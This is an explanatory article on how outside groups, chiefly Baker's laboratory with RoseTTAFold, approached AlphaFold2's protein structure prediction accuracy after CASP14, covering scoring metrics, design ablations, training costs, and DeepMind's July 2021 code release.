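# How groups outside DeepMind matched AlphaFold2, and how long its lead lasted

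## What AlphaFold2 achieved and what outsiders knew about it in December 2020

AlphaFold2 is a neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its amino acids. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, built it and entered it in 2020 in CASP14, the fourteenth round of a blind test that structural biologists hold every two years. It won by the largest margin in the test's history. Other groups then worked to close the gap, some by building their own systems and some by running or retraining DeepMind's. Much the same happened after DeepMind announced a successor, AlphaFold3. Independent assessors score these systems on proteins whose structures nobody has published, so we can measure fairly exactly how long a lead from one breakthrough lasts, which people usually guess.

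### From sequence to structure

Cells build proteins as chains of amino acids (each one in the chain is called a residue), and most chains fold into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, so knowing it helps biologists work out how a mutation causes disease or where a drug might bind. A protein's amino acid sequence is easy to read from DNA, but finding its shape is slow. A lab has to produce the protein in quantity, purify it, prepare a sample (often a crystal) and collect good data, and any of these steps can fail.

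In 2020, known protein sequences far outnumbered known structures. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), the company's announcement of its CASP14 result, reported 180 million known sequences and about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimentally determined structures. Even for humans, the best-covered species, only 35% of proteins had any PDB entry, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, a DeepMind paper of July 2021. Many of those entries covered only a fragment of the protein.

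One way to fill the gap is to simulate the physical forces that fold the chain. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) notes that this remains limited to small proteins of 10 to 80 residues. Comparing related proteins has worked better. As these proteins evolve in different species, their sequences diverge but their shapes stay nearly the same, and when two residues touch in the folded protein, a change in one tends to go with a change in the other. Researchers therefore line up the related sequences position by position, in a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), and look for positions that vary together. They can also supply a template, the known structure of a related protein, to guide the prediction.

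By 2018 the leading groups were using neural networks to turn alignments into structures. Training changes a network's weights (the millions of numbers that determine its behaviour) step by step until its predictions fit the structures in the PDB. Running the trained network on a new sequence is called inference, and anyone with the code and the weights can do it without repeating the training. Distillation trains a model on another model's predictions, and DeepMind used it for AlphaFold2. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how a first version predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences. The team then kept the confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of its examples from them and one quarter from the PDB.

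### How CASP and CAMEO score a prediction

CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) began in 1994 because the field had trouble telling real progress from "postdiction", meaning success on proteins whose structure the predictors already knew, according to Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who were assessors in 2020 (*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, 2021). The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures experimentalists have just solved, or are about to solve, and have not made public. Human teams get up to three weeks to submit predictions, and automatic servers get 72 hours. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures, knowing the entrants only by number. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) reports that 97 research groups submitted more than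 67,000 predictions to CASP14. The assessors judged these on 96 units, ranging from proteins with close relatives in the PDB to "free modelling" targets with no detectable relative there.

CASP takes place only every two years, too rarely to show precisely when other groups matched AlphaFold2. Between rounds, CAMEO (Continuous Automated Model Evaluation) sends prediction servers the sequences of proteins whose structures will soon be released in the PDB, and scores the predictions once the structures appear. It produced 69 targets of medium or high difficulty in about five weeks of May and June 2021.

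CASP's main measure is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one and count what percentage of residues lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström, Å, is a tenth of a nanometre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide). The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Suppose that in a protein of 100 residues, 50 lie within 1 Å, 75 within 2 Å, 90 within 4 Å and 97 within 8 Å. The score is (50 + 75 + 90 + 97) / 4 = 78. On Lupas and colleagues' rough scale, 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall fold is right, 70 means the local layout is right too, and the details start to be right above 80. So 78 is a good model with some of the detail wrong. John Moult, who chairs CASP, informally considers a prediction as good as an experiment at about 90, while Lupas and colleagues put the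 threshold at 95.

Groups also use TM-score and lDDT to compare their systems with AlphaFold2. TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1, also measures how well the overall shape matches, adjusted for the protein's length. Two structures that score above 0.5 share the same fold, according to *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* (2024). The lDDT measures how well a prediction reproduces local distances between atoms, so two correct halves joined at the wrong angle still score well. AlphaFold2 outputs an estimate of its own lDDT, called pLDDT, which Jumper and colleagues checked on 10,795 protein chains. They found little bias. For example, a pLDDT of 90 corresponded to a true score of about 89 on average, although individual proteins varied around that average (the correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.76).

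### The CASP14 result

AlphaFold2's median GDT_TS was 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 on the free-modelling ones. It scored above 90 on about two thirds of the targets. CASP's official ranking, the *TS Analysis*, ordered 146 entries by the sum of their z-scores. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a prediction lies above the average for that target. BAKER, the entry from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, came second to AlphaFold2.

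| Measure | AlphaFold2 | Next best | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed z-score over 92 domains | 244.0 | 92.1 | CASP |
| Median backbone error | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å | Jumper and colleagues |
| Median error over all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å | Jumper and colleagues |

Other groups got a higher GDT_TS than AlphaFold2 on only four targets. Two years earlier, at CASP13, the first AlphaFold had also won, but it had the best model in only about a third of cases.

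The assessors were suspicious at first. At an online meeting in August 2020, when they knew the entrant only as group 427, one of them, Nick Grishin, remarked that it was either "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Lupas's group had X-ray data for a membrane protein whose structure it had failed to solve for almost a decade, and it offered the protein as a target because there was no known structure to copy. With group 427's model, Lupas's group solved the structure easily. That model scored about 80 on this protein, while the next best models scored around 55 and were too inaccurate in their details to be used in the same way.

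The best contemporary estimate of DeepMind's lead in years comes from Mohammed AlQuraishi, an academic who builds prediction networks. After CASP13, he expected the field to reach a median error of 4 Å by 2022, and he wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that the runner-up was roughly on pace for that. AlphaFold2's median error on the same measure was 1.6 Å, which he had not expected before the end of the decade. By that reckoning, DeepMind was most of a decade ahead. However, this estimate relies on one person's forecasts, and AlphaFold2 had just shown that such forecasts can be badly wrong.

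Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that other groups had by then passed the first AlphaFold's level, and that automatic servers, some of them open to the public, were about as good as the best CASP13 entry. AlphaFold2 predicted single chains but not complexes of several proteins, and its accuracy fell substantially when the alignment held fewer than about 30 sequences.

### What DeepMind disclosed

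CASP's programme gave John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold2 team, half an hour on the morning of 1 December 2020, with 15 minutes for questions. The fullest list of what listeners took away is in Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, the paper on RoseTTAFold, the system that Baker's laboratory went on to build with these ideas. They name five features:

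1. The network starts from the raw MSA. Earlier systems first reduced the alignment to statistics about pairs of positions, which discarded any pattern involving three or more positions and left the network no way to ignore badly matched sequences.
2. Attention replaces two-dimensional convolution. Convolution, a technique from image recognition, combines each point on a map of residue pairs with its neighbours on the map. Attention computes how much weight every residue should give to every other, however far apart they sit along the chain.
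3. Two tracks exchange information. One carries features of the sequences and the other a map of distances between residues, and the network repeatedly updates each from the other.
4. The network refines 3D coordinates directly. It uses an SE(3)-equivariant Transformer, an attention network whose output rotates and shifts along with its input, so that it does not have to learn the same shape again in every orientation. Previous methods had refined distance maps instead.
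5. Training runs end to end. The error in the final coordinates passes back through every layer to the input sequence, so all the weights adjust together towards a correct structure.

AlQuraishi heard the same talk and listed four components. He included attention and the exchange between tracks in the first and listed templates separately, and he warned that he could be "very wrong" on the details. He guessed that the network got from a map of distances to atoms in space by producing a cloud of points, which the 3D stage then cleaned up. In the paper that Jumper and colleagues published the following July, every residue instead starts at the same point with the same orientation, and the structure module moves them all into place. The paper also describes the self-distillation step and operations on triangles of residues, which push the pairwise information towards distances that can coexist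 in one 3D object. Neither is among the five features. Jumper and colleagues also removed components one at a time and found that many different mechanisms contributed to the accuracy, so a group that knew all five features still had a lot to work out.

DeepMind said in the announcement that it had trained the system on public data from the PDB and large sequence databases. Training took a few weeks on 128 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips, which DeepMind equated to 100 to 200 graphics processors (GPUs). AlQuraishi considered this a lot of computing by academic standards but unsurprising for the problem. The Big Fantastic Database, one of the sequence collections that DeepMind had assembled specially, was also public, and several other CASP teams used it.

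The figures for inference were more discouraging, but they overstated the computing power AlphaFold2 needed. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that a single prediction had used between 5 and 40 GPUs for hours to days. AlQuraishi called that an "insane amount" and could find nothing in the design, as he understood it, to explain it. DeepMind later found that it could drop the repeated runs it had averaged over at CASP14 with little or no loss of accuracy. Each model then took about a minute on one GPU for a protein of 384 residues.

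### What DeepMind withheld

In December 2020 nobody outside DeepMind could run AlphaFold2. The company had not released the code or weights, or published the full method. It said it was preparing a paper for a journal "in due course" and exploring how to give broader access, but it gave no date for either. Meanwhile, it was working with a small number of specialist groups. Other researchers could send the team a short email, but it warned that it could not answer everyone. The only precedent suggested a long wait, since DeepMind's paper on its CASP13 system had come out in 2020, more than a year after that conference.

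People were annoyed because DeepMind had been more open at CASP13. AlQuraishi recalls that it gave two talks there, detailed enough for many groups to reproduce the results right away, and answered questions freely at a poster session. This time he found the presentation "almost entirely devoid of detail" and thought that withholding so much could "poison the well of goodwill". He hoped the paper would fix this. Nearly six months after the conference, Lupas and colleagues, who had judged the predictions, could still describe the method only "to the extent revealed".

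People who worked on structure prediction also had a personal stake. Minkyung Baek, then a postdoctoral researcher in Seattle and later the first author of the RoseTTAFold paper, said "It felt like I just lost my job", according to Endpoints News' *'They have shown that this is not some impossible thing'* (2021). AlQuraishi advised academics to think hard before competing with DeepMind head-on. For biologists who simply wanted structures, the problem was access, and UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* (2021) describes scientists who had "waited months" for it. DeepMind did not publish the method and release the code until July 2021, which gave outsiders a practical reason to build their own system.

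### Four meanings of catching up

"Matching AlphaFold2" can mean at least four things, and the length of the lead depends on which one is at issue.

The weakest form of matching AlphaFold2 is using it. A lab that can run AlphaFold2 on its own proteins has what it needs for most biology, whether or not it could have built the system. But this access depends on DeepMind's decision to release the model, so when labs gained it is weak evidence of how capable they were.

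A group can also *approach* AlphaFold2's accuracy with a different design. This takes skill, computing power and some idea of what works, but not DeepMind's code. What counts as close is a matter of judgement. A predicted structure with a GDT_TS of 80 may be easily good enough for guessing what a protein does but, as the membrane protein showed, barely accurate enough to help a crystallographer.

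*Reproducing* AlphaFold2 means using the published method to train new weights from scratch. A group that does this no longer depends on the weights DeepMind chose to release, and can alter the design or train it for other purposes. Its success also confirms that the written description is complete enough to follow, though not that the group could have invented the method.

The most demanding meaning is *rediscovery*, reaching the same accuracy with no help from DeepMind. No group could run that experiment after 30 November 2020, because everyone in the field at least knew that such accuracy was possible. The evidence is therefore indirect, and it is mixed. Other groups already had several of the ingredients. AlQuraishi had published an end-to-end network, as had John Ingraham and colleagues, and AlQuraishi's group had spent two years on refining structures in 3D with equivariant networks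 before it was, in his word, "scooped". Baker's laboratory was also feeding templates into its network. But AlQuraishi had expected the field to need until the late 2020s, and the runner-up's results were about on that schedule. Even that schedule included some help from DeepMind, since the runner-up's method, trRosetta, closely resembled the first AlphaFold.

The CASP14 conference is the natural starting date for measuring the lag, because that is when outsiders learned of the result and could begin to respond. DeepMind's own head start was longer. It had submitted its predictions between May and July 2020, so it had a working AlphaFold2 about half a year before the rest of the field heard how good it was.

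## RoseTTAFold, built from a conference talk

David Baker's laboratory in Seattle, the runner-up at CASP14, spent the next few months seeing how much it could achieve with what DeepMind had described in a half-hour talk. Academics felt "a fair amount of doom and gloom" at the time, Baker told Ewen Callaway of *Nature* in July 2021, in a story that Portside reposted as *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses*. But Minkyung Baek had left the talk with ideas she wanted to try, and she, Baker and their colleagues used them to build RoseTTAFold, a neural network that approached AlphaFold2's accuracy without DeepMind's code, weights or written method. "Our work is really based on their advances," Baker told *Science*, as GeekWire reported.

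### Twenty-eight weeks

John Jumper gave the talk on 1 December 2020. By 15 May 2021 Baker's laboratory had a version of RoseTTAFold running in CAMEO, the continuous blind test for prediction servers. The preprint server bioRxiv posted *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track network* on 15 June 2021, though the preprint's identifier contains the date 14 June. *Science* published the final version on 15 July, the same day that DeepMind published its own paper in *Nature* and released its code. The lag after the talk was five and a half months to a working server, six and a half to a public description and seven and a half to a journal paper.

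Most of that time probably went into choosing a design. The final training run took about four weeks, so if the CAMEO server ran the finished network from the start, the group must have settled on the design by mid-April. According to the preprint, the group tried many ways of passing information between the parts of the network because DeepMind had provided no implementation details. Six of the paper's authors developed the network, and most of the others supplied experimental data or worked on applications.

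The group already had trRosetta, the network behind its CASP14 entries, and it trained RoseTTAFold on an extended version of trRosetta's data. It could also use PyRosetta, which builds atomic models from predicted distances; DeepAccNet, which estimates how accurate a model is; and Robetta, the laboratory's public prediction server. A group new to the field would probably have needed longer, even with the same notes from the talk.

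### How the three tracks update one another

RoseTTAFold keeps three descriptions of a protein at once and repeatedly uses each to correct the others. Baek and colleagues call them tracks.

The sequence track (1D) holds the multiple sequence alignment as a grid, with one row for each related protein and one column for each position in the chain. Each cell contains 384 numbers, which initially encode the amino acid at that position and gain more information as the network runs. The distance-map track (2D) holds 288 numbers for every pair of residues, which the network uses to determine the distance between the two residues and their relative orientation. If a related protein has a known structure, its distances and angles help fill in the initial map. The coordinate track (3D) holds the positions in space of each residue's three main backbone atoms.

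One full round of updates has six steps:

1. **Sequences update themselves.** The network applies attention along each row of the alignment, which relates the residues of one protein to each other, and then down each column, which relates the different proteins at one position.
2. **Sequences update the map.** For each pair of positions, the network measures how strongly they vary together across the alignment, and adds the result to the map.
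3. **The map updates itself.** Attention along its rows and columns spreads information between pairs that share a residue.
4. **The map updates the sequences.** The network turns the map into attention weights, so that each residue in the alignment draws mainly on residues that the map places nearby.
5. **Sequences and map update the coordinates.** An SE(3)-equivariant Transformer, the kind of network that DeepMind had mentioned in the talk, connects each residue to its nearest neighbours in space and predicts how far each should move.
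6. **Coordinates update the sequences.** The network applies attention again, this time allowing each residue to draw only on those within 8, 12, 16 or 20 Å in the current structure. The next round then carries this information on to the map.

The second step adds evolutionary evidence to the map. Suppose that positions 12 and 60 are each lysine, which has a positive charge, in half of the related proteins and glutamate, which has a negative charge, in the other half. For each protein, the network makes a table of amino acids at position 12 against amino acids at position 60, then averages the tables over the whole alignment. If the two positions vary independently, four cells of the average table each hold a quarter of the total. If they always have opposite charges, only two cells are filled, with half each. A sharp pattern like this suggests that the residues touch. RoseTTAFold does the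 same averaging with learned features instead of raw amino acids. The idea came from CopulaNet, a network that another group had published.

For the rows in the first step, the group adapted an idea from MSA Transformer, a network that Roshan Rao and colleagues had posted in February 2021, more than two months after CASP14. Related proteins have similar shapes, so they can share one set of attention weights instead of each having its own:

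attention = softmax(Σₙ Wₙ Qₙ Kₙᵀ)

Here Qₙ and Kₙ are matrices that the network computes from the nth sequence, and their product gives a score for every pair of residues. Wₙ gives less weight to parts of a sequence that align badly. The network adds up the scores over all the sequences, and the softmax function converts the totals into weights that sum to one. Baek and colleagues call this "soft-tied" attention.

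RoseTTAFold runs the first four steps eight times without coordinates. A simpler network then proposes initial coordinates, and RoseTTAFold runs all six steps five times. AlphaFold2 differs mainly in that it starts work on the coordinates only after it has finished processing the sequences and the map.

### What each design choice was worth

The supplement to the *Science* paper compares twelve designs, which shows roughly how much the group gained from DeepMind's hints and how much it had to work out itself. The table below gives the results on three measures. Geometry loss is the penalty for assigning low probability to the true distances and angles between residues, so lower is better. To measure contact accuracy for a chain of L residues, Baek and colleagues took the network's L most probable contacts between residues far apart in the chain and counted how many were real. lDDT, which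 here uses one carbon atom per residue, applies only to designs that output coordinates.

| Design | Geometry loss | Contact accuracy | lDDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One track: precomputed alignment statistics, convolution | 5.56 | 54% | – |
| One track: learned alignment encoder, convolution | 5.49 | 56% | – |
| One track: learned encoder, axial attention | 5.14 | 58% | – |
| Two tracks: cross-attention from map to sequences | 5.54 | 54% | – |
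| Two tracks: direct attention from map to sequences | 5.18 | 58% | – |
| As above, with a better way of merging new features into the map | 5.01 | 60% | – |
| As above, with soft-tied attention | 4.84 | 62% | – |
| As above, with a larger network | 4.50 | 67% | – |
| As above, with a final 3D module | 4.54 | 67% | 0.70 |
| Three tracks: coordinates updated before map and sequences are in step | 4.63 | 64% | 0.68 |
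| Three tracks: coordinates updated afterwards | 4.36 | 69% | 0.72 |
| As above, with a final 3D module | 4.39 | 69% | 0.77 |

Two of DeepMind's hints helped straight away. Letting the network learn its own features from the raw alignment raised contact accuracy by two percentage points and cut the loss by 0.07. Replacing convolution with attention, applied along the rows and columns of the map in turn (axial attention), added another two points and cut the loss by 0.35.

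The exchange between tracks was harder to get right. Baek and colleagues considered the update from the map back to the sequences the most distinctive feature of AlphaFold2, but the talk had not covered how to do it. Their first two-track design used cross-attention, a standard method from machine translation. With this method, the network calculates afresh which parts of the map matter to each part of the alignment. The design got 54% of contacts right, four percentage points below the best one-track design and no better than the old-fashioned design they had started from. Direct attention, which takes the weights straight from the map, recovered the four points and cut the loss by 0.36.

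Similarly, adding the third track made the results worse when the network updated the coordinates before the map and the sequences had finished exchanging information. Changing the order raised contact accuracy from 64% to 69%. When both designs included the final 3D module, the three-track design scored two percentage points higher than the two-track one on contact accuracy, and 0.77 against 0.70 on lDDT.

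A correct list of AlphaFold2's features was not enough to build from, because a poor implementation of a good idea could be worse than leaving the idea out. But the group knew from the list which ideas were worth repeated attempts. A group without it might well have dropped the two-track design after the first disappointing result.

The table gives one figure for each design, with no margins of error, so a difference of a point or two could be partly luck. Some of the third track's benefit may also come from the network's larger size. The supplement mentions a two-track network with 76 million parameters (weights), while the finished three-track network has 130 million. If the comparison used that two-track network, size changed along with the number of tracks, and enlarging the network had earlier gained five points.

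### Training on eight graphics processors

The training data came from the PDB as of 17 February 2020, before CASP14 began. The group sorted the 208,659 protein chains in this dataset into 22,922 clusters of related sequences so that heavily studied families would not dominate. In each pass through the data, or epoch, the network trained on one randomly chosen chain from every cluster. Two hundred epochs came to about 4.6 million training examples.

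The group trained the network to predict the distances and angles between residues, place the backbone atoms, and estimate the lDDT of its own prediction, all at the same time. They gave errors in the backbone coordinates a weight of 0.05 at first and raised it to 0.2 during training, while errors in the other two tasks kept a weight of 1.

Memory was the main constraint. The group used eight 32-gigabyte V100 GPUs, each of which could hold only one example at a time. Long proteins did not fit, so the network trained on crops of at most 260 residues, often made of two separate stretches of the chain. The alignment also had to fit within 16,384 cells, which left room for about 63 sequences in a 260-residue crop.

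The run took about four weeks:

8 GPUs × 28 days × 24 hours = 5,376 GPU-hours

That is about 5,400 GPU-hours. AlphaFold2 trained on the equivalent of 100 to 200 GPUs for "a few weeks". If that means three weeks, it used between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, or roughly ten to twenty times as much. The comparison is loose because the chips differ and DeepMind's conversion to GPUs was approximate. The 5,400 figure also excludes the search over designs that preceded the final run, for which Baek and colleagues give no total.

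To predict a new structure, RoseTTAFold processes many overlapping crops and averages the results, giving more weight to those with higher predicted accuracy. An end-to-end version then produces backbone coordinates directly. A PyRosetta version instead passes the predicted distances and angles to the laboratory's older modelling software, which builds a complete model with side chains, the parts by which amino acids differ from each other. The PyRosetta version was more accurate. Baek and colleagues attributed this to the end-to-end version leaving out side chains and to memory limits that had kept them from training it fully.

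### How close it came to AlphaFold2

RoseTTAFold approached AlphaFold2's accuracy but did not equal it. When Baek and colleagues compared the systems by average TM-score on the CASP14 targets, AlphaFold2 came first and RoseTTAFold second, ahead of the group's own two-track network. Without human help, RoseTTAFold also clearly beat the human-guided BAKER entry and the two best automatic servers from CASP14, Zhang-server and the laboratory's own BAKER-ROSETTASERVER.

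The CASP14 test was retrospective. The network had not trained on the targets, because its training data ended before the contest, but the group could see how each version scored on them. In CAMEO's blind test, RoseTTAFold did better than every other participating server on the 69 targets from 15 May to 19 June 2021. The preprint had reported the same ranking on the first 28.

First place in CAMEO is less useful for judging how close RoseTTAFold came to AlphaFold2, which the paper does not name among the competitors. It names Robetta, the laboratory's existing server; IntFold6-TS; SWISS-MODEL, which builds models from the known structures of related proteins; and BestSingleTemplate, a baseline that CAMEO's organisers had introduced for reference. RoseTTAFold was thus the best server available to biologists at the time, which was important for those who needed a structure right away.

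The reported errors give a rough idea of the remaining gap. On CASP14 targets, the RoseTTAFold models that DeepAccNet rated as accurate (a predicted lDDT above 0.8) were off by 2.6 Å on average, with a TM-score of 0.89. AlphaFold2's median backbone error over all its CASP14 targets was 0.96 Å. These are different statistics, so their ratio means little, but RoseTTAFold's better predictions were evidently still less precise than a typical AlphaFold2 prediction.

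People at the time described the result differently. UW Medicine announced that the researchers had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance. Physics Today's *Deep learning opens up protein science's next frontiers* called RoseTTAFold "similarly capable" and noted that Baek had worked with "only a rough idea of the model's architecture". Mohammed AlQuraishi's description fits the numbers best. He found the improvement over trRosetta impressive but judged the system "not quite yet at AlphaFold2 level" in a tweet. Jim1348 (2021), a volunteer on the laboratory's Rosetta@home message board, quoted the tweet the day after the preprint appeared.

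Why did it fall short? Baek and colleagues offered several possible reasons, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Limited memory is the most convincing explanation. The larger two-track network in the design search did much better than the smaller one, but the group could not enlarge it further because it had run out of GPU memory. Memory also restricted RoseTTAFold to the top 1,000 sequences in an alignment, when more than 10,000 were often available. The group found that predicting a protein in crops and combining them gave better structures than predicting it whole, apparently because each crop could use the 1,000 sequences most relevant to it. They had begun testing a more memory-efficient design that could use the whole alignment, but it needed more training before they could compare it fairly.

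Another possible explanation was that DeepMind had run its network repeatedly for each prediction, while RoseTTAFold made a single pass. This explanation looks weaker in hindsight, because DeepMind's repeated runs turned out to add little. The RoseTTAFold group also tried repeated runs, feeding predicted structures back in as templates and drawing different random samples from the alignment. Some of the resulting models were better than the single-pass one, but the software for estimating accuracy could not reliably identify them.

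Baek and colleagues also acknowledged that a different architecture or training objective might explain the gap. DeepMind's paper, published the same day, made this more plausible because it described self-distillation and operations on triangles of residues, neither of which RoseTTAFold used.

The last possible explanation is expertise. "We don't have any deep-learning engineers in our lab," Baek told *Nature*. Jinbo Xu, a computational biologist at the University of Chicago who worked on neither project, suspected that engineering skill and greater computing power explained DeepMind's success, according to Portside. He may be right, but the effect of expertise is hard to separate from the other explanations. Skilled engineers might, for instance, have found ways to fit a larger network into the same memory.

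### A crystal that had resisted solution

A small difference in average accuracy can determine whether a model is useful to an experimentalist. The clearest example in the RoseTTAFold paper is glycine N-acyltransferase (GLYAT), an enzyme from cattle. Crystallographers had excellent X-ray data from three crystal forms of it but could not work out its structure.

In crystallography, a detector records how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction but loses the phases, the relative timing of the waves, which are needed to compute where the atoms are. One remedy is molecular replacement. The crystallographer takes a model that should resemble the protein and tries it in many positions and orientations in the crystal to find the placement that best explains the data. The phases calculated from that placement are a starting point for solving the real structure. If the model is too inaccurate,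 the right placement does not stand out from the wrong ones.

Phaser, a widely used program for this, rates each placement by its log-likelihood gain, which measures how much better the placed model explains the data than chance would. A placement that scores 60 or more for a single copy of the protein is almost always correct, while one that scores below 30 is probably wrong.

The closest usable relatives of GLYAT in the PDB shared only 12% of its sequence, and searches with them failed in three different programs. Once they had the structure, Baek and colleagues went back to find out why. They put the PDB models exactly where they belonged in the crystal and calculated the scores that a perfect search would have found:

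| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| PDB models, correctly placed | 7 to 11 |
| Best PDB model, top result of a full search (wrong placement) | 22 |
| Five RoseTTAFold models | 88 to 148 |
| The same five, weighted by their estimated errors | 117 to 188 |

The best PDB model scored 11 in the correct position and 22 in a wrong one, so no search with it could have found the answer. All five RoseTTAFold models scored well above 60, and the structure was then straightforward to solve in all three crystal forms.

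The last row of the table shows the value of a model that comes with an honest estimate of its own errors. Crystallographers describe how blurred an atom's position is with a number called the B-factor, and atoms with a high B-factor contribute less to the calculation. The group converted the estimated error of each residue into a B-factor:

B = (8π²/3) × (estimated error)²

An estimated error of 1 Å gives a B-factor of about 26, and an error of 2 Å gives about 105, so parts of the model count for much less as their estimated error grows. This weighting raised the lowest score from 88 to 117. The increase was not necessary for GLYAT, but it might have been for a protein whose models scored around 50.

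RoseTTAFold models also helped solve the structures of three other proteins after earlier attempts had failed. Crystallographers had spent four years on one of them, a fungal protein called Lrbp. The default RoseTTAFold models failed for Lrbp too, but the group succeeded after generating more varied models from eight different alignments and deleting every residue with an estimated error above 1.3 Å. Models from trRosetta, which had been near the top of the field a year before, failed in all four cases.

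AlphaFold2 had done the same for Lupas's membrane protein at CASP14, and within about half a year an academic network could do this kind of work too. These four proteins are not enough to estimate a success rate, however, because the paper does not present them as a random sample of difficult crystals.

Baek and colleagues also predicted structures for 693 sections of medically important human proteins that had no close relative of known structure. They rated 245 of the models (35%) as high quality and 28 as clearly poor. The other 420 fell in between, partly because of flexible regions, missing partner molecules and the limits of the method.

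### Predicting complexes

RoseTTAFold could also predict how several proteins fit together, which AlphaFold2 had not done at CASP14. This was partly a by-product of the memory shortage. The network had trained on crops made of two separate stretches of a chain, so its training examples already included gaps in the sequence. The group reasoned that it might be able to process two different proteins as one chain with a gap. They joined the two sequences, added 200 to the residue numbers of the second protein to mark the break, and ran the network as usual. Previously, researchers had generally predicted each protein separately and then tried to dock the rigid shapes together.

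The group tested RoseTTAFold on 68 pairs of *E. coli* proteins whose joint structures were known. Baek and colleagues write that "in many cases" the models were very close to the real structures, with a TM-score above 0.8. The supplement shows that 24 of the 68 pairs, about a third, reached that level. Another 22 pairs scored zero for contacts between the two proteins, which means that the network had put them together wrongly. Even so, this was a promising start for a network that had never trained on a complex. Predicting a complex took about 30 minutes on one GPU.

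The group then modelled a human complex of four chains, the immune signalling protein interleukin-12 bound to its receptor. This time they also gave the network a known structure of a related complex as a template. The model fitted an existing electron microscopy map that had been too blurred to show how some parts made contact. It suggested contact points that researchers might target to block interleukin-12 without affecting its relative interleukin-23.

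### Who could use it, and who paid

In June 2021, Baker's laboratory opened RoseTTAFold to the public through the Robetta server, where a biologist could paste in a sequence and get back a structure without installing anything. The Institute for Protein Design (2021), to which the laboratory belongs, counted more than 4,500 submitted proteins in the first month. Baker gave *Nature* a slightly later figure of more than 5,000, from about 500 people. GeekWire reported that an assistant professor at the Technical University of Denmark wrote that RoseTTAFold had made it possible to solve an enzyme structure that had caused his group "a lot of headache". Other scientists ran the program themselves, and the NIH Director's Blog noted that dozens of research teams had downloaded it.

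For about a month, any biologist could use RoseTTAFold, while hardly anyone outside DeepMind could use AlphaFold2. The academic group was therefore ahead on access, though its predictions were less accurate.

The institute advertised a prediction in "as little as ten minutes" on a gaming computer. The end-to-end version takes that long on one consumer GPU for a protein of fewer than 400 residues, excluding the initial search for related sequences and templates, which takes about an hour and a half. Larger proteins need a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. The PyRosetta version needs only 8 gigabytes but then takes about an hour to build the full model on 15 processor cores.

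The project also had corporate, philanthropic and public support. Microsoft funded Baek and Baker, and Baek and colleagues thank it for "generous gifts of Azure compute time and expertise" (Azure is its cloud computing service). Money also came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt; the Washington Research Foundation; and public and charitable funders including the US National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust. Many universities can afford eight GPUs for a month, but a long search over designs is harder to pay for, and the donated computing time probably mattered most for that search.

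The group released the code under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use, but licensed the trained weights only for non-commercial use. A drug company could therefore study and adapt the program, but the licence for the weights did not allow it to use the trained network in its commercial work.

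## DeepMind's code release and ColabFold's free public service

On 15 July 2021, seven and a half months after John Jumper's talk, DeepMind released AlphaFold2. A laboratory with a powerful server could now run the original instead of an approximation. Most biologists don't have such a server, but a month later three academics posted ColabFold, which runs DeepMind's network through a free web page.

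### What DeepMind published and what it left out

The *Nature* paper came with a 61-page supplement describing the full architecture and training procedure, according to course material from VIB, a Belgian life sciences institute (*Publications, GitHub code and database*). DeepMind published the code on GitHub. A week later, DeepMind (2021) listed the contents as the source code, a trained model and a script for predicting the structures of new sequences.

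Outside scientists could start using DeepMind's trained model at once, although Kahn (2021), in *DeepMind unveils how it solved a 50-year-old scientific challenge*, mistakenly told *Fortune*'s readers that they would have to train the network themselves before they could predict anything useful. Carlos Outeiral, then a doctoral student in computational biology, reported in *AlphaFold 2 is here* (2021) that he ran proteins of up to 600 residues on a university-grade server and got a structure every time.

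DeepMind did not release AlphaFold2's training code, which is why another group later built OpenFold. It also withheld the alignments it had trained the network on. Jumper and colleagues name the public databases the team searched to make the alignments, but anyone retraining the network would have to repeat those searches for every training protein and for the 355,993 sequences used in self-distillation.

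Without the training code, outsiders also had trouble checking the released weights against the paper. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had reviewed the paper before publication, wrote a blog post, *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), praising a trick in which the network trained on two separate stretches of a protein stitched together. A reader could not find the trick in the published paper. DeepMind had described it in an earlier draft but removed it because the CASP14 model had not used it. The reader then worried that the released models might differ from the paper in other ways that nobody could detect.

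### The cost of training

The paper replaces the "few weeks" of DeepMind's 2020 announcement with more exact figures. Each of the 128 TPUv3 cores handled one protein crop of 256 residues at a time. The main stage took about a week and some 10 million examples. A second stage of about four days used longer crops of 384 residues and larger alignments. One run therefore took:

128 cores × 11 days × 24 hours = 33,792 core-hours

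DeepMind had equated the 128 cores to between 100 and 200 GPUs, so one run took about 26,000 to 53,000 GPU-hours, or five to ten times as many as RoseTTAFold's final run. Self-distillation needs two runs, which together take 22 days, consistent with the "few weeks", and use between 53,000 and 106,000 GPU-hours. The true total is probably higher, even without counting the designs that DeepMind tried and discarded, because the released system contains five models with different random seeds.

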